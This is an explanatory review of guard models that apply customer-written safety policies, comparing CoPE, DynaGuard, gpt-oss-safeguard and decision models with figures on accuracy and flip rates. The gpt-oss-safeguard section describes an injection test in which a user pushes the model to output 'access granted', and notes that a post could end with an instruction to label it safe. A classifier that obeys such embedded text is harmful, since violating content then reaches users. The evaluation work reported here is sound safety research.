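# Customer-written safety policies and how faithfully classifiers enforce them

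## How a guard model applies a written policy

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether messages, posts or an AI system's output break a rule. Companies use guard models with chatbots, on social platforms and, more recently, with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Older guard models have their rules built in. Newer ones take the rules as ordinary text each time they run, so an organisation using one can write its own rules, called the customer policy, and change what the model blocks by editing them.

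A written policy is easy to edit, but a guard model's verdicts sometimes do not change to match. Faithfulness is the degree to which verdicts follow from the supplied policy text and change when its meaning changes. It matters to the provider, which supplies the model, and even more to the deployer, which uses the model under its own policy.

### What goes in and what comes out

Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, gives developers a sample policy with one rule, which forbids requests for credentials or secret keys. The developer's program sends the policy to the guard model along with the request. The model returns a 1 and the category "secrets" if the request violates the policy, or a 0 and no category if it doesn't. To forbid something else, the developer rewrites the rule without changing the model.

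Meta's Llama Guard takes four inputs, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) list in *Llama Guard*: numbered categories of forbidden content with a description of each, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's, the conversation, and the required format of the answer. The second input is needed because a harmless question can get a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning. Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the numbers of the broken categories. The probability that the model assigns to that first word also serves as a score, so a deployer can set the threshold for taking action.

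Some guard models, such as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, also return their reasoning. In the model's documentation, OpenAI recommends the raw reasoning for developers and safety staff and advises against showing it to general users. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ask models for the violated-rule set, the exact list of rules in a policy that a piece of content breaks, instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. This makes the task harder but the answer easier to check, since a bare "unsafe" can be correct even when the model applied the wrong rule.

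When a guard model follows a supplied policy, "safe" means only that the content breaks none of that policy's rules. If the policy covers only drugs, for example, a model that follows it faithfully would label a bomb recipe safe. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for text and images, states that the final answer depends on the active policy, so a danger the policy does not cover may still be labeled safe.

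In a chat product, the guard model can check the user's message before it reaches the chatbot and the chatbot's reply before it reaches the user. Social platforms have more choice about timing. In *A Typology of Moderator Practices and Community Guidelines*, Charles, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 online mental health communities with human moderators and distinguished premoderation (before other members can see a post), postmoderation (after they can) and reactive moderation (after someone raises a concern). A guard model can be used for all three, but it needs to be fast for premoderation. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for images, notes that an upload or a generation often has to wait for the guard model's decision, so an accurate but slow model may be useless.

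Large operators therefore tend to check content in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's system for biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers flag content that may be relevant and a slower reasoning model reviews it. This saves a good deal of computing, but the slower model never applies its written rules to content the fast classifiers miss, however well those rules are drafted.

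### From fixed categories to supplied policies

The moderation tools available in 2023 used a fixed taxonomy, a list of harm categories learned in training that users cannot redefine by editing text. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns what the examples marked unsafe have in common. OpenAI says the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", but infers one from the labels. To change a category, the company has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier.

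A policy-conditioned guard model receives the policy as input each time it classifies content. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was an early and partial example. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under a single taxonomy of six categories and trained the model on three quarters of them. During training, they varied the list of categories in the model's input. Sometimes they removed categories that an example did not violate. Other times they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that relied on the content alone would get these relabelled examples wrong, so the training rewarded using the list.

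Both alterations switch whole categories on or off, but neither changes what is allowed within a category, which customers often need to do. Llama Guard's drug category covers statements that could help people "to illegally produce, transfer, or consume" controlled substances. A deployer can delete the category, or rewrite its description and hope the model follows it, but this training procedure did not teach the model to forbid help with transferring drugs while permitting advice on consuming them.

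For *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had annotators sort chatbot replies into safe, unsafe and controversial. For each controversial reply, the annotator wrote a strict rule that would make it unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe. The model had to give opposite answers about the same reply depending on which rule it received. Of the 13,252 training examples, 2,297 came with a strict or loose rule. The researchers also mixed irrelevant rules into about half the training examples, since a real policy contains many rules and only a few bear on any one message.

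Open models built specifically to apply supplied policies followed in late 2025, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the much smaller model in *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025). Work in 2026 extended the design to agents. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that the same action by an agent can deserve different judgments under different policies. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), the model first searches a tree of policies for the one that applies, then classifies the content under it. The two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average.

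The two designs are not always easy to tell apart. Chakrabarti and colleagues count IBM's Granite Guardian among the few systems that deliberately accept a policy as input, whereas Zhang, He and colleagues list it with the fixed taxonomies, together with the whole Llama Guard series. The difficulty is partly that almost any language model will accept a new policy in its prompt, whether or not it was trained to let that policy override the old one. A product page may not show whether it was.

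### One post, two correct labels

Suppose two organisations use the same guard model. One runs a harm-reduction forum, where people who use drugs share advice on reducing the risks. Its policy allows dosage warnings and bans offers to sell drugs. The other runs an app for schools, and its policy bans both. Somebody posts: "The pills going round this week are much stronger than usual. Take half of what you normally would, and never alone."

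The correct label is "allowed" on the forum and "violation" on the school app. Whether a label is correct depends on both the policy and the content, so giving each post a single label in a test set assumes one policy for everybody. Chakrabarti and colleagues evaluate their model using test cases that each include both a policy and content.

The forum and the app are invented, but real platforms disagree in the same way. Carpenter, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the content rules of 11 platforms in *Which social media platforms facilitate monitoring the opioid crisis?* All 11 prohibit selling or soliciting opioids and permit discussion of research or policy, but they differ on whether people may discuss personal recreational use. The specialist forums Bluelight and Drugs-forum permit it, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok do not. Reddit permits it only in certain communities, and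 YouTube lets people talk about drug use but not show it.

Even communities with similar aims set different rules on discussing dosage. Charles and colleagues found some mental health communities that allow harm-reduction discussion, one that asks members to avoid specifics about quantities, and another that bars members from naming the doses their own doctors have prescribed. There are decent reasons to allow such discussion. *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, a study of a Polish-language forum, concludes that such sites need more detailed information on dosages and on interactions between substances. A school also has decent reasons to be stricter, and it can adapt an existing policy instead of writing one from scratch. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces a set of policies written as prompts, including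 one on age-restricted goods and services.

### Good scores from a model that ignores the policy

Tests of guard models often report precision, recall, F1 and accuracy. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall is the share of violations that the model catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it drops sharply if either one is low. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

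In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, 20 offer to sell drugs, 10 warn about dosages and 70 are about other things. Model A follows the policy but makes mistakes. Model B ignores the policy and flags any post that involves drugs.

| Posts | Number | Correct label on the forum | Correct label on the school app | Flags from A under the forum policy | Flags from B under either policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
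| Offers to sell | 20 | violation | violation | 18 | 20 |
| Dosage warnings | 10 | allowed | violation | 0 | 10 |
| Other posts | 70 | allowed | allowed | 6 | 0 |

Under the forum policy, A raises 24 flags, and 18 of them are right, so its precision is 75%. It catches 18 of the 20 violations, so its recall is 90%, and its F1 is about 82%. B raises 30 flags, and 20 of them are right. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 80%. A's accuracy is 92%, and B's is 90%. On the school app, B makes no mistakes.

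A and B might look equally good on these figures, even though B ignores both policies. A forum that chose B would find out when its dosage warnings began to disappear. If the hundred posts included one dosage warning instead of ten, B's accuracy on the forum would rise to 99%. B scores well because the two policies treat most content the same way, and B's content prior happens to match that shared treatment. A content prior is a model's learned tendency to call certain content harmful or harmless regardless of the supplied policy.

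A tester can expose it by keeping the same ten dosage warnings and replacing the forum policy with the school policy. This is called a counterfactual policy test. The flip rate is the share of such cases in which the verdict changes as the new policy requires. B has a flip rate of zero, while A's is 100% if it flags all ten warnings under the school policy.

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts labelled under OpenAI's moderation policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.837 without adaptation, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with a few worked examples added. These results give some support to Inan and colleagues' claim that the model adapts to a new policy. But the categories added only 0.01 to an already high score,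 presumably because Meta's policy forbids most of what OpenAI's does. A test with so much overlap is poorly suited to detecting a model that disregards the policy in its prompt.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues found something similar in a pilot study on about 1,800 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 65.1% of the time, both with and without a policy description. They blame the coarseness of the description, and they may well be right, because a rule against "unethical" content gives a model no information it did not already have.

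Their main experiment separates accuracy from rule-following more clearly. On the ShieldLM test set, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an accuracy of 79.2%, the highest of the models they had not trained themselves. It followed loose rules in 87.1% of cases and strict rules, which required it to call borderline replies unsafe, in 50.0%. Qwen-14B-Chat, an open model with 14 billion parameters, was slightly less accurate at 77.3% but followed strict rules 76.5% of the time. ShieldLM, after training on paired rules, followed loose rules 88.6% of the time and strict ones 93.4%. These models are old and the exact numbers no longer matter much, but the comparison between GPT-4 and Qwen still shows that a more accurate model can be worse at following strict rules.

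Developers now openly design guard models to counter the content prior. *LPG* (2026), for instance, requires its guard model to commit to the meaning of specific policy text at each step of its reasoning, instead of falling back on "diffuse safety priors".

### From the rule-writer's intent to the action taken

Suppose the forum's dosage warning disappears. The guard model may have misread the policy or reached the wrong verdict, but it's also possible that the policy's text didn't say what its writer intended, or that the platform took the wrong action after the verdict.

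A rule-writer who wants to allow dosage warnings might write "no posts that encourage dangerous drug use", but that wording could also prohibit the warnings, since advice to take half a pill is, on one reading, advice to take drugs. OpenAI says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps in protection and overly broad filtering. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that a vague policy also lets a model rely on general cultural associations about what seems offensive, so a correct verdict no longer shows that the model used the policy's text.

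A wrong verdict can also occur when the policy is clear but the model misreads it, by skipping an exception or by giving a word its everyday meaning when the policy defines it differently. The model's written explanation may help diagnose this, but not reliably. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy they were supposed to interpret. ShieldLM writes its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation cannot have guided the verdict. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained the model to write the analysis first, accuracy on their own test set fell from 89.3% to 85.8%.

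Where one system serves many policies, the model may also have applied the wrong one. *Jev-Guard* reports 93.10% accuracy in finding the right place in its policy tree, so in about 7% of cases the search fails before classification begins. If a forum post is matched to the school's rules, the model can apply those rules faithfully and the post can still be wrongly removed.

A guard model can read a policy correctly and still give the wrong verdict. It may identify an exception that applies but output "violation" anyway, or it may produce a middling score that falls on the wrong side of a cut-off chosen for a different product.

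OpenAI leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. The forum might delete a flagged post at once, hold it for a moderator, or leave it up and send its author a note. With a precision of 75%, one flag in four is a mistake. If the forum deletes flagged posts automatically, each mistake removes a legitimate post, possibly a warning about strong pills. If a moderator checks the queue first, most mistakes may only delay a post by a few minutes.

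## What developers report about models trained to follow supplied policies

Llama Guard's training rewarded the model for using the list of categories in its input, and ShieldLM's did the same with strict and loose rules. Since 2025, developers have tried several other ways to train models to use the policy text. Most of the published evidence on how well these methods work comes from the developers' own tests.

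### CoPE and contradictory examples

CoPE is a guard model with nine billion parameters from the company Zentropi. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it using a method they call contradictory example training. Each example has a policy, a piece of content and a label. The same content appears many times with different policies, and its label depends on the policy.

The researchers chose seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which they define as incivility towards other people in a conversation. For each subject they wrote a moderate "seed" policy with a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They then wrote four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict, which gave each subject five levels of strictness. They loosened a policy by removing or narrowing its prohibitions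 and adding exceptions, and tightened it by doing the opposite. They also worded the five policies differently, even where the ideas were the same.

For some subjects, they then made three to five minor variants of each of the five policies, changing a definition and leaving the rest of the wording alone. For example, one variant of a hate speech policy might drop one group from the list of protected groups, so that insulting that group no longer counts as a violation. A model that had only learned to tell strict-sounding policies from lenient-sounding ones would get these cases wrong. Together, the two kinds of variation turn one seed policy into about 15 to 25 policies.

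The contradictions help because a model that ignores the policy can't classify the same post correctly under all of them. Suppose a post violates the three strictest of five policies on a subject. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer all five times, so it can be right at most three times. In general, if a post violates *v* out of *k* policies, such a model can be right in at most the larger of *v*/*k* and 1 − *v*/*k* of cases. If all the policies forbid the post, that limit is 100%, and the example does not train the model to use the policy. The useful examples are posts that some policies allow and others forbid, which is presumably why the researchers picked subjects where they could find content of widely varying intensity.

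Labeling by hand for so many policies would have taken too long, so SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, produced most of the labels. People reviewed the cases where two wordings of the same policy led to different labels. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to read a policy and a post and output a single 0 or 1.

The researchers held back some of the content and some of the policy variations for the test. The table gives F1 scores in percent. Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma have fixed taxonomies, so the researchers left these models out on subjects those taxonomies don't cover.

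| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal set | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech, internal set | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content, internal set | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm, internal set | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment, internal set | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE equals or beats GPT-4o in every row, although Chakrabarti and colleagues put it at about 1% of the size. The largest gap is on harassment, where GPT-4o flagged no harmless posts (100% precision) but missed about five violations in six (17% recall). It evidently applied a much narrower definition of harassment than the one in the policies, and a different prompt might have helped. CoPE's 73% on harassment is its lowest score, and the researchers don't know whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject explains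 it. They give no scores for violent threats or drug sales.

Ethos is the only test set in the table that comes from outside Zentropi. CoPE ties with GPT-4o on it, and the two fixed-taxonomy models finish within two points of CoPE. On the internal hate speech set, the same two models trail CoPE by 17 and 11 points. This is probably because Ethos uses a fairly conventional idea of hate speech, which Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have already learned, while the internal set contains unusual policies. The Ethos result therefore shows that CoPE can recognise hate speech in somebody else's data, but it is weak evidence that CoPE follows policies. The internal results are better evidence of that, although Zentropi wrote the policies and oversaw the labels.

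The researchers didn't test Gemma 2 9B before fine-tuning or train a second version on the same posts with only one policy per subject. Without these comparisons, it's hard to tell how much of CoPE's lead comes from the contradictory policies and how much from ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of examples in Zentropi's format.

The method also restricts the kind of policy a model can learn from. Chakrabarti and colleagues used only policies on which readers would agree closely, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between two readers' labels. They avoided rules that require a judgement about whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many real policies contain such rules, including bans on misleading health advice or on posts meant to humiliate someone. The researchers suggest the restriction may be healthy because it forces people to spell out their criteria. That's reasonable for a forum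 that can rewrite its own rules, but less so for a company whose rules repeat the wording of a statute.

CoPE's developers trained and tested it only in English, and they haven't checked systematically whether it treats demographic groups differently. CoPE also gives no reasons for its verdicts, so a moderator who disagrees with one can't see which policy clause the model relied on.

### DynaGuard and rules about anything

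CoPE was trained on many versions of a few policies, whereas *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 policies on almost any topic a business might care about. The team, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and then removed the ambiguous ones. The rules include "Do not discuss religion", "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days".

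The researchers combined these rules into policies. Most of the policies are short, but the longest has 103 rules. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between an invented customer and an invented company's chatbot. In some conversations, the customer tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule. The resulting dataset, DynaBench, has 61,500 training examples.

GPT-4o labelled the conversations. Because the task is supposed to be hard for models like GPT-4o, the researchers made labelling easier by showing it one rule at a time, whereas DynaGuard has to check all the rules at once. A conversation counted as a violation if the chatbot broke any of the rules. Human annotators reviewed 743 of the more difficult training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

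The researchers put more work into the test set, which has 543 conversations. For each conversation, they wrote a short description of how the chatbot breaks or keeps the policy, and language models helped turn the descriptions into dialogue. None of the rules appear in the training set, and the policies are longer, with a median of ten rules compared with four in training. Annotators rechecked 25 of the conversations and agreed with the label in 24.

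Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to assign a higher probability to the correct label, given a set of rules and a dialogue. For a third of the examples, it also learned to produce a reasoning trace before the label. Half of the data for this stage came from DynaBench and half from four older safety datasets, whose labels the researchers turned into simple policies such as "Do not print harmful content". The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model made several attempts at each case and training favoured those that scored above the average for that case.

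The finished model has a reasoning mode, in which it analyses the rules before it answers, and a fast mode, in which it answers immediately and can add an explanation afterwards. The table compares F1 scores, in percent, for the eight-billion-parameter version in both modes and some of the other models that Hoover and colleagues tested.

| Model | DynaBench | Average of six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
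| DynaGuard, reasoning | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard, fast | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, which DynaGuard builds on | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| GuardReasoner | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, a guard model that also reasons before answering, has the best average on the safety benchmarks but one of the worst scores on DynaBench. A deployer who chose it for its safety scores would get poor results when using it to enforce a returns policy.

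The lowest scores in the table slightly exaggerate the problem. To test Llama Guard 3, the DynaGuard paper added a single category called "Policy Violations" and told the model that breaking any rule in the policy counts as unsafe. Llama Guard's training contained nothing like this, so its 13.1% score partly reflects the unfamiliar format. The abstract's claim that DynaGuard is competitive with frontier reasoning models is also generous, since the only commercial model in the main results is GPT-4o-mini, a small one.

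A smaller experiment is more informative because it changes only the training data. Hoover and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, which scored 26.7% on DynaBench, a test of rule-following, and 41.0% on the WildGuard safety test. Training on safety data alone raised its WildGuard score to 79.6% but its DynaBench score to only 33.3%. Training on DynaBench alone raised the scores to 75.4% on DynaBench and 68.0% on WildGuard. Training the model to follow rules therefore improved its recognition of harm much more than safety training improved its rule-following.

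In the same experiment, training on labels alone brought Qwen3-4B to 75.9% on DynaBench and 53.2% on WildGuard. Adding reasoning traces and reinforcement learning barely changed the DynaBench score (75.4%) but raised the WildGuard score to 68.0%. This suggests that reasoning helped the model with unfamiliar material but not with the kind of rule it had trained on.

Much of DynaBench isn't about safety. A rule such as "Never use emojis" tests whether a model can follow instructions. One of DynaBench's policies tells the chatbot to connect a customer to a person after the customer has used the word "representative" four times, which largely tests counting. Hoover and colleagues also demonstrate DynaGuard on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, where its feedback raised another model's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%. These tests give little indication of how well a model would screen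 for self-harm.

Odd rules are useful for measuring faithfulness, though, because a guard model is unlikely to have learned assumptions about customer surveys or discounts, so it can't do well by relying on them. But such rules don't test the harder case, in which the policy allows something the model has learned to flag. DynaBench includes some of these cases, such as a medical policy that permits anatomical terms, and some policies that forbid language most taxonomies would accept. However, these are only two of the 16 types of difficulty in the test set, and the headline score combines them with the rest.

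### gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works through how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. The method comes from Safety Reasoner, the slower model in the company's staged system for biology and self-harm. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether the training included the same content under conflicting policies, as CoPE's did.

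Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. They can also read the model's reasoning, find the policy clause it misunderstood, reword that clause and try again. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner in a similar way when it launches a product, often starting with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks.

In its technical report, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The table shows this multi-policy accuracy alongside F1 scores on two public test sets, all in percent.

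| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% accuracy isn't comparable to CoPE's F1 scores, because it counts an input as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. If a model is right about each policy 86% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get five policies right together about 47% of the time. With ten policies, it would need to be right about 93% of the time on each to do as well. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy can't be calculated. The figure is still relevant to a deployer who sends all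 its policies in one request, because the model got at least one policy wrong on more than half of the test inputs.

Training raised the larger model's multi-policy accuracy 13.8 points above that of gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model it started from, but raised its score on each public set by less than three points. The public sets mostly contain familiar kinds of harm, which the original model could already recognise. Despite having more than five times as many parameters as the 20b model, the larger model is only 2.7 points better on multi-policy accuracy.

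OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a company with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data may be better off with the older design. It also says reasoning is slow and expensive. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing, which few other companies could afford.

OpenAI's technical report also includes a test in which a user tries to make the model output "access granted" although its instructions forbid this. The 120b safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases, compared with 78.0% for gpt-oss-120b. For the smaller pair, the figures were 51.2% and 63.9%. OpenAI considers this less important for gpt-oss-safeguard because it doesn't recommend the model for conversations with users. But the result still matters for classification, because a user can end a post with an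 instruction to label it safe. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often such a trick would work.

The report's multilingual results come from a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, and OpenAI acknowledges that the exam doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content under a policy.

The gpt-oss-safeguard model also gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documentation describes a software wrapper that leaves the score field empty because the model gives no calibrated probability. A deployer therefore can't set the wrapper to delete posts when the model is confident and send doubtful ones to a moderator.

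### Decision models and verdicts without text

Decision models return probabilities instead of text. They became popular in September 2026, when the company TypeSafe released Jev. Competitors released their own within weeks, and in October more than a quarter of the AI requests passing through a router run by the cloud company Vercel went to decision models, according to Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026). Most of those requests probably had nothing to do with safety. For example, Dubois (2026) used Jev to send customers to the right specialist agent in *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya*. But decision models are well suited to questions such as "Does this post break the following rule?"

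A program sends Jev a "state", which is the material to judge, and one or more questions with set types of answer. *Not everything needs an LLM* (Yoon, 2026) describes three types: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a score on a scale. Each answer comes with a probability. If the model is well calibrated, answers with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

A language model can give a verdict without generating text. After it has processed its input, it has a numerical score for every word that could come next. A chatbot picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The simplest kind of decision model uses only the scores for the permitted answers. If "yes" has a score of *a* and "no" has a score of *b*, the probability of "yes" is eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ). With scores of 2 and 0.5, that probability is 82%. Llama Guard's score, which uses the probability of the first word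 of its answer, already worked in much this way in 2023.

Zentropi's decision model, CoPE-B-S1, can check a post against many policies in one pass. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that when a model answers several questions in one prompt, its verdict on one policy can affect its verdict on another. For example, it might be more likely to label a post a threat if the post also clearly breaks the harassment rules. Checking each policy separately avoids this, but every added policy requires another run. Zentropi reports that it trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent. It still suggests rerunning uncertain decisions one at a time before taking a sensitive action, so some interference presumably remains.

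CoPE-B-S1 also saves computation by processing a long policy once and reusing the result for each new post. Zentropi calls it the most policy-steerable model of its size, based on the company's own benchmark, where CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766 and Jev scores 0.622 (Zentropi, *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community*, 2026).

Musubi, a company that makes moderation tools, released PolicyLM-1.7B in October 2026. It has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than CoPE, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category in a policy. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents it as a way to enforce custom rules in live chat, where models that write out their answers are too slow. *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that it takes less than 50 milliseconds per message.

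In its documentation for PolicyLM-1B, an earlier and smaller version of PolicyLM-1.7B, Musubi warns that the model decides "mostly from the content itself", so "editing one rule and expecting the verdict to flip is unreliable" (*PolicyLM-1B*, on the site of the hosting company Baseten). Musubi advises customers to enforce whole policies instead, to put the decisive clause first, and to send flagged content for review rather than act on it automatically. PolicyLM-1.7B may well do better, but a customer who plans to edit single clauses should check before relying on it.

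The 1B model's design allows this kind of failure. It places a marker before each category name and converts the model's internal state at that marker into a probability. Musubi calls this approach schema-conditioned, a term *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana et al., 2026) also uses for its guard model. The model can use the policy text in its input, but the policy and the content share a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, so a long policy has to be shortened to fit. The output also doesn't show whether the model used a rule's full text or only a category name like "Insults".

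When a model outputs probabilities, somebody also has to choose the cut-off for a violation. For PolicyLM-1B, Musubi recommends a threshold of 0.46 with its built-in harm taxonomy and 0.115 with a custom policy. A post that scores 0.3 under a customer's own rules should therefore count as a violation, although 0.3 looks like a fairly confident "no". Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, have noticed people leaving the threshold at 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task. With PolicyLM-1B, this would let through many of the violations that the model had detected. Zentropi points out that no single calibration suits all platforms, because their content differs. The right threshold presumably depends on the policy too, so it may change when a customer edits the policy.

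Yoon describes a system at the software company PostHog that looks for personal information in summaries of user sessions. Asking two narrow questions, one about real names and one about contact details or IDs, produced about a tenth as many false flags as asking a single question. This suggests that a customer may get better results from a decision model by splitting a policy into its parts, at least when the parts are separate. An exception that applies to several rules is harder to split off.

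A few comparisons come from people who don't sell decision models, but none settles how faithfully these models apply a policy. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), from the software company Red Hat, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. All three matter to buyers, but a model could do well on them and still fail to apply an edit to its policy. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) covers 21 systems and 534 decisions, most of them unrelated to safety. Jev came first in a ranking that gives equal weight to intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. On intelligence alone it scored 90, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, scored 97 at about six times the price.

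### How new the held-out policies are

Developers usually test a guard model on policies that weren't in its training data, which is better than reusing the training policies. But these held-out policies can still closely resemble the ones used in training.

Chakrabarti and colleagues chose CoPE's held-out policies at random from the variations they had written, so each one covers one of the seven training subjects, follows the same layout and comes from the same team. In subjects with definitional variants, the training set may contain a policy that differs from the held-out one by a single definition. The researchers argue that a model trained on both very strict and very permissive policies can handle anything in between, and their results are consistent with that. The test didn't cover customer policies on other subjects, such as gambling, or in other layouts, such as those with definitions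 in an appendix.

The separation between training and test data is stronger in DynaBench, since no rule appears in both, and industry partners helped choose the test categories. But the same researchers wrote the instructions for both sets, and language models helped with the dialogue in both. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its own policies with its own labels, and doesn't state in its report whether it used any of the test policies in training.

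Shared authorship matters because policy writers have habits. A team might always list exceptions after prohibitions, or use "promote" to mean something narrower than "discuss". A model can learn these habits from thousands of examples, and it will then score higher on the team's held-out policies than on policies written by other people. The effect could be small, but a test can't measure it if the same people wrote every policy.

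Before-and-after comparisons within one study avoid some of these difficulties. Qwen3-4B's score on DynaBench rose from 26.7% to 75.4% after training. Both versions were tested on the same policies and labels, so a badly labelled conversation affects both scores. The improvement is too large for noise to explain, but part of it could come from learning the format, since the training data included thousands of policies in that style. The improvement on WildGuard, which other researchers built, is better evidence that the model learned something more general.

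Some newer projects test familiar and unfamiliar policies separately. *PolicyShiftGuard 7B* is an image model trained first on randomised policies and then on pairs of cases near a policy's boundary. Its model card lists one set of test cases for policies like those in training and another for policies that have shifted. For text, Musubi and ROOST, a non-profit that distributes open safety tools, announced a workshop for 27 October 2026 called "Does a Model Follow Your Rules?" They asked participants to bring a policy they already work with and run it through several models, which at least ensures that the developers didn't write it.

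## Experiments that change the policy and keep the content fixed

A counterfactual policy test keeps the content fixed and changes the policy, which makes it the most direct test of faithfulness. Whatever the model has learned about the content applies equally under both policies, so apart from randomness in the output, only the policy text can change the verdict. The result still depends on how the tester counts changed verdicts and on whether the second policy requires a different verdict.

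### Counting flips

Suppose a tester collects 100 posts that each break one rule in a policy, and then deletes that rule. If no other rule covers the posts, the correct verdict changes from "violation" to "allowed" for all 100. An imaginary model gives these verdicts:

| Verdict under the full policy | Verdict after the deletion | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| violation | allowed | 50 |
| violation | violation | 30 |
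| allowed | allowed | 20 |

The verdict changed as required in 50 of the 100 cases, so the flip rate is 50%. The tester could also exclude the 20 posts that the model did not flag under the full policy, since there was no flag to withdraw, and report 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. Counting every post that the model allows after the deletion gives 70%, but this is a bad measure because a model that never flags anything would score 100%.

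Deleting rules only tests whether a model stops flagging the content those rules prohibited. A model that passes may still fail to enforce a new prohibition, so a full test also needs cases where the policy becomes stricter.

### Removing only the violated rule

*LPG* (Johns Hopkins University, May 2026) ran the deletion test on conversations from DynaBench, DynaGuard's test set. For each conversation that broke its policy, it deleted the rules that were broken and kept the others. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% with reasoning on. DynaGuard-8B, despite its specialised training, did so in only 36%.

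The team also deleted the whole policy. All three models then called nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. So DynaGuard flags these conversations only when it is given some rules, whereas a model with a strong content prior would flag them whatever the policy said. But the rules often don't have to include the one that the conversation broke. Perhaps DynaGuard has learned what a rule-breaking dialogue usually looks like, with a customer pressing the chatbot until it gives in, and flags such dialogues whenever it is given a policy.

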